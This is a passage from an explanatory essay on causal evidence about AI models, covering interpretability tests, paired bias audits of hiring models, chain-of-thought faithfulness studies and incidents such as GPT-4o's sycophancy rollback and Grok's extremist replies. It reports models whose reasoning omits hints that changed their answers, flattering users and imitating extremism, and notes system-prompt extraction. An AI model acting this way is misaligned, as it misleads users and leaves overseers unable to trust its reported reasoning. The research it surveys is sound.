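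In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for each. About half of the claims could be read as going beyond the evidence. For example, papers reported patching results with phrases such as "the circuit", which suggests that no other circuit would work. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", so the researchers call these cases potential gaps and do not conclude that the findings are wrong.

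They also hold that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. This seems too strict for claims about a single activation in an open network, because the researcher can change that activation and rerun the prompt that produced the error. A doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with a different treatment. Claims about a concept are harder to verify, because the researcher must also show that the activation represents the concept. So are claims that a component was necessary, because she must specify what else stays fixed.

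### Findings that did not carry over

Several early successes did not carry over to other tasks or inputs. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that using patching to locate a fact in a network did not predict where editing the weights would work best. Patching shows where information passes during particular runs, while an edit has to change what the network does on every text that draws on the fact. Joshi and colleagues cite other work from 2023 in which edits failed once someone paraphrased the question. They also cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues as a case where a probe detected a concept accurately but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behavior.

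In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a different problem, which they called the hydra effect. They ablated parts of a network and found that later parts compensated, so the output changed less than expected. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network's score for the right answer is *p* + *q*, where *p* comes from an early layer and a later layer computes *q* = 4 − *p*. On an ordinary text, *p* is 3 and *q* is 1, so the score is 4.

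| Intervention | *p* | *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ablate the early layer | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablate the early layer and hold *q* at its old value | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The early layer has a large direct effect, but its total effect is zero because the later layer compensates when the early layer is ablated. A researcher who only ablates the early layer finds no effect and may conclude that it does nothing. If she also holds the later layer's output fixed, she finds an effect of 3.

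The network has not adapted as Lucas's firms do, because its weights and the rule *q* = 4 − *p* are the same in every row. Describing the network as a list of separate contributions, 3 from the early layer and 1 from the later one, fails because removing the first contribution changes the second. In Hoover's terms, the contributions are not variation-free. A description that includes the later layer's rule predicts all three rows, and a researcher can change its mechanisms one at a time.

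A component's importance therefore has no single value until the researcher says what she is holding fixed, as with LeRoy's conditional causation. Developers may also be able to train networks whose parts are easier to change separately. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a training penalty that pushed features toward right angles with one another reduced the interference between them when researchers intervened.

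### Testing a whole explanation with causal abstraction

Ablation and patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. To test a claim about the computation, a researcher can write a simple causal model of it and check whether intervening on that model predicts the effects of matching interventions on the network.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure using a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, *S*, and then adds the third.

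| Run of the simple model | *S* | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Input 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Input 1, 3, 5, with *S* from the other run | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The researcher suspects that a hidden unit holds *S*. She runs the network on both inputs, copies that unit's activation from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, and looks at the output. An output of 9 + 5 = 14 supports her hypothesis. If the unit instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the copied value would be 11 and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. The two algorithms are observationally equivalent because both add correctly on every ordinary input, and their outputs differ only under intervention.

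In the general definition that Geiger and colleagues use, a map *τ* translates the network's states into states of the simple model, and a map *ω* translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. The two maps must agree for every intervention *i* in a stated class:

*τ*(network run under *i*) = model run under *ω*(*i*).

A simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model. A variable in the model can correspond to several neurons. In one example, one neuron is active when the first input exceeds the second, and another is active when the second exceeds the first. The model's variable "the inputs are equal" is true when the two neurons have the same value.

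The match is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have imperfect interchange accuracy, which means it solves the task in a different way from the one proposed.

Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search, a common method for finding such a variable, learns a rotation of the activations. It rotates the activations from both runs, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and continues the run. Training adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the simple model's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed.

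### What an average score conceals

An intermediate score can mean that an explanation is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate the statement "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", where each letter stands for a simple comparison that is true half the time. The model was right on 99.7% of test cases. One activation in the middle of the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 0.78.

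Li and colleagues tried to explain the score by drawing a graph, connecting two inputs if swapping the activation worked in both directions. They then looked for groups of inputs in which nearly every pair was connected. One group contained mainly inputs for which "*A* and *B*" was false, so the answer was *C*. For the others, "*A* and *B*" was mostly true. Swaps usually worked within each group but often failed between them, which suggests that the activation held *C* rather than the final answer.

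The size of the score fits this reading. Suppose the activation holds only *C*. After a swap, the network computes its answer from "*A* and *B*" in the original input and *C* in the other. The answer is always right when the other input's *C* is true, which happens half the time. When it is false, the answer is right only if "*A* and *B*" has the same value in both inputs, with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81. A wrong explanation can score that well because the two accounts usually predict the same output.

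The score also depends on which interventions the researcher chooses. In one of Asiaee's examples, each swap replaces a random selection of variables. A 0.1 probability of replacing each variable tests the explanation under mild changes, and a 0.5 probability under much harsher ones. Asiaee therefore asks researchers to state the distributions of both inputs and interventions before they report an average.

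With those stated, ordinary statistics can limit the error. For a score between 0 and 1, the average over *n* randomly chosen interventions lies within √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If 1,000 patches restore 80% of the difference on average, the 95% interval is 0.76 to 0.84. This holds only if the researcher decided on 1,000 patches in advance. If she checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look good, she needs a wider interval that stays valid however often she looks. Asiaee's simplest version of such an interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.89 in this example. A more efficient version, which accounts for how much the scores vary, required 10 to 30 times less testing in his experiments.

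Researchers can also look for failures without biasing the average. With Asiaee's method, they can choose interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they still draw some from the original distribution and weight each result to correct for how often they chose that intervention.

### Many explanations for one network

More data cannot help us choose between explanations that already have perfect scores. Méloux and colleagues showed how many such explanations there can be by training a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to list every circuit in it, where a circuit is a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR without error.

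They then looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logical operations, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit that were consistent with its activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that might hold their intermediate steps. Algorithms can compute XOR through different steps, for instance as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". They found 159 arrangements with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

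As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations, which gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys compared with language models, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

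Some of the disagreement may not matter, because an operator can use either of two circuits if they give the same predictions for every intervention she might make. Méloux and colleagues allow for this pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to support prediction and control. But explanations that agree on the tested interventions may disagree on others, such as changing two places at once, and a perfect score doesn't show when that will happen. Khanzadeh and colleagues' certificates address part of this problem, for interventions up to a stated size.

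Another problem arises when the map between network and model is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can take any form, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important assumption is that every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart. An unrestricted map can then do the computing itself, by recovering the input from the activations, calculating the algorithm's variables, and choosing new activations that lead to the required output.

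The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that training could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. For this task, their most complex map reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% on a small, untrained network with random weights. On language models with random weights, they reached 100% on a task like the one with Anna and Ben. But one proposed algorithm required an intermediate variable that copied the whole first item, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map they tried.

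### Restricting the map and testing random networks

One remedy is to allow only simple maps. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which can rearrange information but can't do much of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues followed a language model through its training, and it began to learn the name task after about 3,000 steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training began, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

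This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that impression formally. Restricting the map to be linear assumes that networks store variables linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so. A researcher who uses only linear maps could therefore miss a variable that the network uses. Linear maps also retain some of the original problem, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

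Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If the explanation scores as well there, it can't be evidence of anything the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing the trained network with other versions, such as one with only some layers randomized or one from partway through training. In the paper's test on probes, the comparison with random weights removed some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

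The paper calls this a low bar, because training a network can raise the scores of many explanations at once. In the XOR network, a random control could show that training had produced the 85 circuits, but it could not distinguish between them. The paper identifies two sources of this ambiguity. Sometimes too many kinds of explanation could fit the data, as with a flexible probe, and restricting their form helps. Other times the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, so researchers need more varied interventions, such as disabling several pathways at once.

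### Testing an explanation on new inputs

An explanation that fits only the training examples should fail on others. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names, and its interchange accuracy was low when they tested it on different names. This showed that the map relied on particular names, which a test on familiar names had not revealed.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an explanation of how a model succeeds can also predict when it will fail. The experiments mainly used an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on five tasks. Earlier work on the name task had suggested that the model computes whether the answer is the first or second name in the text. To judge whether the model's answer to a new text was correct, Huang and colleagues copied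 the activation that held this variable into the model's runs on a series of familiar texts. If the answer to the new text was its first name, the model should then give the first name in each familiar text. The more often the model gave the expected name, the more confident they were that its answer to the new text was correct.

They compared this method with two that need no knowledge of the mechanism. One used the probabilities the model gave its own answers, and the other trained a probe to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

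| Method on the name task | Familiar kind of text | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the causal variable | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Model's own probabilities | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe at the last word of the prompt | 0.822 | 0.607 |

Changing the language lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%, but Huang and colleagues' causal method still identified almost all of its errors. The method did best in eight of ten such changes, which included typing mistakes, distracting text and new wording, and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Invariant causal prediction also relies on the principle that causes keep predicting an outcome when other conditions change.

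The result shows that at least some explanations capture more than the examples used to find them. When explanations have equal interchange accuracy, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's errors. But the method needs a good account of the mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on subjects from law to algebra, it did slightly worse than the model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the simple model leaves out most of what the network does.

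Activations with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted errors better, but some in early layers had nearly perfect interchange accuracy and predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the name task, for example, a model may correctly work out that the answer is the first name but then lose track of what that name was. Testing only the early variable would not detect this error.

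## What can be learned by varying only a model's inputs?

The prompt is a good place to intervene for researchers with only API access, because they can choose every word they send even though they can't patch activations. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's name affects the decision. She sends each application twice, changing only the name, so the quality of the application can't confound the comparison.

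Because of sampling, two runs of the same prompt can give different decisions, so the auditor needs many pairs. Before collecting data, she writes down which names she will use, how many applications she will send and which outcome she will compare. She sends the two versions in each pair in random order and close together in time, so that a hidden change in the served model is unlikely to affect only one of them.

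### The arithmetic of a paired audit

Suppose she sends 1,000 applications under both names and gets these decisions:

| | Accepted under the second name | Rejected under the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted under the first name | 450 | 60 |
| Rejected under the first name | 40 | 450 |

The model accepts 51% of applications under the first name and 49% under the second. The difference is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2.0 percentage points. Its standard error is

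√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1.0 point.

If she had instead sent 1,000 applications under the first name and a different 1,000 under the second, with acceptance rates near 50%, the standard error would have been √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000), or about 2.2 points. She would have needed about 5,000 applications per name to match the precision of the paired design.

Even the paired result is borderline. McNemar's test, the usual test for such data, excludes the 900 applications that received the same decision under both names and checks whether the 60 to 40 split among the other 100 could be due to chance. With the standard correction for small counts, the statistic is (20 − 1)²/100 = 3.61, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

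Pairing helps because applications differ in strength, and the model accepts the strong ones under either name. If the model accepted every application with a probability of one half, half the pairs would disagree by chance and the standard error would return to 2.2 points. The auditor can reduce this noise by sampling each version several times, but that doesn't reduce the error from testing a limited number of applications. If the name's true effect varies between applications with a standard deviation of 10 points, an audit of 50 applications can't get the standard error below 10/√50, or 1.4 points, however often she repeats each prompt.

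Auditors often set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. This removes most of the sampling noise, but the audit then misses any change in probability that doesn't change which token is most likely. If changing a name in the input lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the decision stays the same, even though a much smaller drop, from 51% to 49%, would reverse it.

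### Two audits of automated decisions

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings in the United States. The two profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively white in one and distinctively Black in the other. The design follows a field experiment with human employers, which found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of white names. The table shows five of the models.

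| Model, year of release | Only the white name accepted | Only the Black name accepted | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (−0.61 to 0.27) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) |

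GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored white names. Nine of the 13 later models favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of these gaps are not statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think changes in training after 2023 explain the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, and changing only the names in the input can't show which part of a model's history produced the gap.

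An average near zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b's decision differed within 2,803 pairs (12%), but in nearly equal numbers in each direction. This may be because particular names mattered, or because almost any change of wording could change a close decision. Pairs of names from the same group would help distinguish these explanations by showing how often any change of name alters the decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looked for such uneven effects in nearly a million model-written summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés. It found that names had rare but consequential effects, which a smaller study might miss.

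Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models. They were following up a study of requests for charitable aid, in which models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the same reversal would appear for Black names in hiring. It did not. Nor did any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups survive correction for multiple testing. (Without a correction, 36 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 84% of the time.)

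A null result is weak evidence against an effect unless the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their audit estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the audit could have missed small effects in triage. In hiring, where they collected more data, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the charity study.

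In the ranking task, models that saw one application under four names tied all four every time, but they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The ties are therefore not evidence about race in particular. For their estimates, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. This also let them measure the effect of position. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any difference between groups.

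One of the study's side experiments shows how failed pairing can produce a misleading gap. When the instructions were reworded for a subset of hiring requests, there seemed to be a gap of 0.32 against Black names. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. When the same applications were compared, the gap shrank to 0.01.

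The two audits conflict less than their main findings suggest. Vohra and Ravikiran also found a slight advantage for Black names when models rated applications one at a time, 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but it was not statistically significant after correction. They used only 12 base profiles in each field, so their thousands of requests are weaker evidence about other applications than the 6,006 postings are.

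### The signal and the trait

Both audits identify the effect of a name in a text, but not the effect of the applicant's race, because a name also suggests social class, age and sometimes national origin. Suppose a model ignores race but accepts applicants whose names sound middle class 10 percentage points more often. If 70% of the white names on an auditor's list sound middle class and only 50% of the Black names do, she will find a gap of 2 percentage points between white and Black applicants. The gap would disappear if she chose names that matched on class.

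In LeRoy's terms, the effect of a signaled trait is implementation neutral only if every way of signaling it has the same effect. This condition often fails for language models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, so both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. An auditor who tested names should therefore report an effect of those names, and test other cues before drawing conclusions about the trait.

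An audit also holds fixed many things that differ between real groups of applicants. Suppose names have no effect, but a gap in employment lowers the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. If 30% of one group's applicants have such a gap and 10% of the other's do, the first group's acceptance rate will be 4 points lower, even though every paired test of names would show no effect. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether the gap matters for the job, which no experiment on prompts can settle. Removing names from applications wouldn't remove every cue to demographic identity, since models can infer it from the prose of a résumé.

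### Edits that change several things at once

A name is easy to swap because it is only a word or two, but changing how confident or polite a text sounds means changing many words throughout it. *Explaining The Behavior Of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms With Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) makes the same point about images. A single pixel may contribute very little to a network's output, while the features people ask about, such as a curved beak, consist of many pixels.

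Sani and colleagues also show why an auditor can't identify causes just by looking for features correlated with the output. In their simulated pictures, vertical bars and circles determined the label, and circles made rectangles more likely. The outputs of a network trained on these pictures were therefore correlated with rectangles. Their method infers causes from patterns of statistical independence. Even when they left circles out of the candidate features, it classified rectangles as correlated with the output but not a cause of it. An experimenter who could add a rectangle to a picture without changing anything else could test its effect directly, without this method.

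Changing one feature of a text usually changes others. Suppose an auditor uses a language model to rewrite applications in a more confident tone, and the audited system's acceptance rate rises by 5 percentage points. The rewrites are also 40 words longer, so she makes a second set that adds 40 words without changing the tone, and acceptance rises by 3 points. If the two effects add up, the remaining 2 points are due to confidence and anything else the rewriter changed, such as vocabulary or the order of the facts. The auditor can try the double rewriting that Reber and colleagues used for reward models, or use several rewriters that make different mistakes. If the estimates from different rewriters agree, side effects are a less likely explanation.

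### Does a model's reasoning name the cause of its answer?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Developers hope to monitor this text for signs of trouble, which works only if it accurately describes what influenced the answer. The text is in effect a set of causal claims about the model, and normally nobody knows the true causes well enough to check them. An experimenter can get around this by adding a cause to the input and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

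Yanda Chen and colleagues did so in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, in four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
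3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In Young's 41,832 runs, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer 36% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and an answer taken from a database without permission 79% of the time.

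DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time in the first study and 75% in the second. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the served model may have changed, and that his judge may have defined acknowledgment more broadly. The choice of judge clearly matters, since two methods of classifying his transcripts gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer.

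The third step also counts some changes that the hint did not cause. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer 5% of the time without a hint and 25% of the time with one. If the hint never stops the model from picking that answer, then a fifth of the times it picks the answer with the hint, it would have done so anyway. Reasoning that leaves out the hint may be accurate in those cases.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) allow for this in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* by subtracting a baseline, the rate without a hint. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, mostly on science questions that each model could usually answer. When given a simple hint, every model followed it without mentioning it at a rate above the baseline. The excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most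 often were not the ones that most often failed to mention them.

Commercial models show a similar spread on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave the hinted wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged about half of the wrong hints, and the other two acknowledged almost none.

The way a cue arrives can also affect whether a model's reasoning mentions acting on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 stated it less often when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The wording was identical, so this comparison isolates the source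 of the cue fairly well, although the tool version also adds a tool call to the conversation. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. This result is harder to interpret because replacing a summary with emails also changes the wording, the format and the amount of inference required.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. When they sampled many chains of thought for each question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Extra samples made little difference for less conversational hints. But a model with only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each attempt has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once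 in 16 independent attempts, and someone monitoring a deployed model usually sees only one.

They also found that even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint, the hint sometimes changed the answer partly by changing the reasoning. This finding is more important for causal questions because it shows that the written steps can be a cause of the answer while leaving out what caused the steps.

A hint experiment can catch an omission but can't show that a model's account of its reasoning is complete, because a model that mentions the planted hint may still leave out other influences. The rates also describe only the cases the researchers kept. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how much such a choice can matter in a related test, which edits a step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should.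 Counting only the problems that GLM-5.3 had originally answered correctly raised its score by 7.4 points.

### Mechanisms that the tested prompts can't separate

Pan and Pan also describe two rules that give the same correct answers by different methods. Suppose a prompt asks how many pens are in 3 boxes of 4, and a note in the prompt gives the answer as 12. One rule multiplies the numbers and the other copies the answer from the note. If the experimenter changes the 4 to a 5 and leaves the note unchanged, the first rule gives 15 and the second still gives 12.

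An auditor can separate two possible rules if she thinks of both and can write a prompt on which they differ. Some pairs are harder to anticipate. A hiring model might infer social class from a name and favor middle-class applicants, or it might have learned a separate adjustment for each common name. The two mechanisms could agree on every name in an audit and differ on a name that was rare in the training data. More prompts would help, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, so no audit can try them all.

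Some mechanisms, like the two algorithms for XOR, produce the same output for every possible prompt, so only an intervention inside the network could distinguish them. The difference matters to a developer who plans to change the model, though not to someone who only sends prompts to a model with fixed weights. For example, if retraining stopped the hiring model from inferring class, the gap between names would disappear under the first mechanism and remain under the second.

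## What do updates and rollbacks of a deployed model show?

Providers retrain and reconfigure their models every few weeks for their own reasons, so people outside the company get regime changes without arranging them. Learning from these changes requires, as Hoover's stability test did, a history of what changed and when, which usually only the provider has. What an update can show therefore depends on what changed, who knows about it and what stayed the same.

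### A rollback tests the whole bundle

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several changes that had shipped together. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, others concerned the model's use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not list the rest. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together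 they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

If the old version flatters less than the new one on the same requests, the update as a whole caused the difference. The rollback can't divide that effect among the parts. Suppose, with invented rates of flattery, that one of two stories is true:

| Version of the model | The feedback reward is enough | All three changes are needed |
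|---|---|---|
| None of the changes | 12% | 12% |
| Feedback reward only | 20% | 12% |
| Memory and fresher data only | 12% | 12% |
| All three | 20% | 20% |

The launch moved users from the first row to the last, and the rollback moved them back. Both stories predict the same rates in those rows and in the third row, so training a version without the feedback reward wouldn't distinguish them either, although it would fix the problem. Their predictions differ only in the second row. In the right-hand story, the 8 points also can't be sensibly divided among the three changes, because removing any one change removes all 8 points.

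OpenAI tests adjustments separately before it combines them, so it probably had a model like the one in the second row. But none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Filling in the table afterward would require a training run for each combination of changes, which is 8 runs for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, a day before it rolled back the weights, so a comparison of the public service before and after the rollback may reflect both changes. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the new prompt after the rollback. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts used with the update and after the rollback, and Fortune (2025) reported that he found differences that could have caused the flattery. But if he extracted the first prompt before Sunday night, those differences may be OpenAI's repair. OpenAI can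 separate the two effects by running both sets of weights under one prompt, but it has published no measured rates of sycophancy for either set.

OpenAI's best causal evidence before the launch came from an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That result may well have been correct, but the test measured approval, which a flattering model can raise. OpenAI decided to launch partly because of a sound experiment that measured the wrong outcome.

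### Finding the responsible line

Changes to a model's instructions are easier to analyze piece by piece than changes to its training, because anyone with the instructions can delete one line and run the model again. xAI reported doing something like this in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on the social network X.

According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought outdated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's view,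 these lines led Grok to go along with any extremism already in a thread.

To run such a test properly, an engineer would collect the posts that had drawn offensive replies and send each one many times, with and without a given line, while keeping the weights and the other instructions fixed. Any difference in the rate of offensive replies beyond sampling noise is the effect of that line on replies to those posts when the other lines are present. If the lines about tone and engagement can each make Grok imitate a thread, deleting only one would leave the other to cause the imitation. Testing them one at a time would then wrongly suggest that neither has an effect, as in the patching example.

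xAI had also changed something else. Over the July 4 weekend, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports, the company had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The statement about the outdated lines leaves this out. If the weekend instruction was present in all of xAI's test runs, the tests show what the outdated lines did in its company, and they might have done less without it. Four conditions would settle this: both sets of instructions, each alone, and neither.

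The evidence also all comes from xAI. The text, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, includes no prompts, number of runs or rates. Outsiders can accept that xAI found lines whose removal helped, but they can't check how much each line mattered or whether the three lines were the whole cause.

xAI added that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as Wccftech reported. This is right about the timing, if the weights stayed the same while the behavior changed. It doesn't follow that the weights made no difference. Another model given the same three lines might have stayed polite in an extremist thread. In Haavelmo's terms, the weights had no factual influence on the change that night, but their potential influence may have been large.

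On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its program that lets Claude models read and edit a programmer's files. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task required more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

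When many evaluations are run, one score may fall by chance, so agreement between the two models matters. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how large the random variation was. Even if the drop was real, it doesn't explain why an instruction about length would hurt coding. The model may have needed the extra words to work out its next step, in which case the shorter output itself did the damage. Or the instruction may have made the model hurry in general.

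### When a habit outlives its instruction

Removing an instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training while following it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. By GPT-5.4, staff noticed that most uses of the word came from conversations in which users had selected a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

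On its own, that is only an association, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI looked for a cause in training and found that the reward meant to encourage the personality tended to favor creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without them. Comparing answers to the same problem removes the influence of the topic, though the answers with those words may also have been more playful in other ways.

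OpenAI then tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They became more common at nearly the same relative rate in both conditions, even though the reward applied only with the prompt. This suggests that the habit had spread beyond the prompt that first produced it. Some of the model's own answers also went into later training data, which would reinforce the habit.

Mentions of goblins fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. The fall would be about two-thirds if the personality's former users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else. But GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Retiring the personality changed the instructions given to the model but did not undo the effect of earlier training on the next model's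 weights.

OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If a later model rarely mentions goblins, that will be the combined effect of both measures. Training a model on the filtered data while keeping the reward would show whether the reward still matters.

### The same weights, served badly

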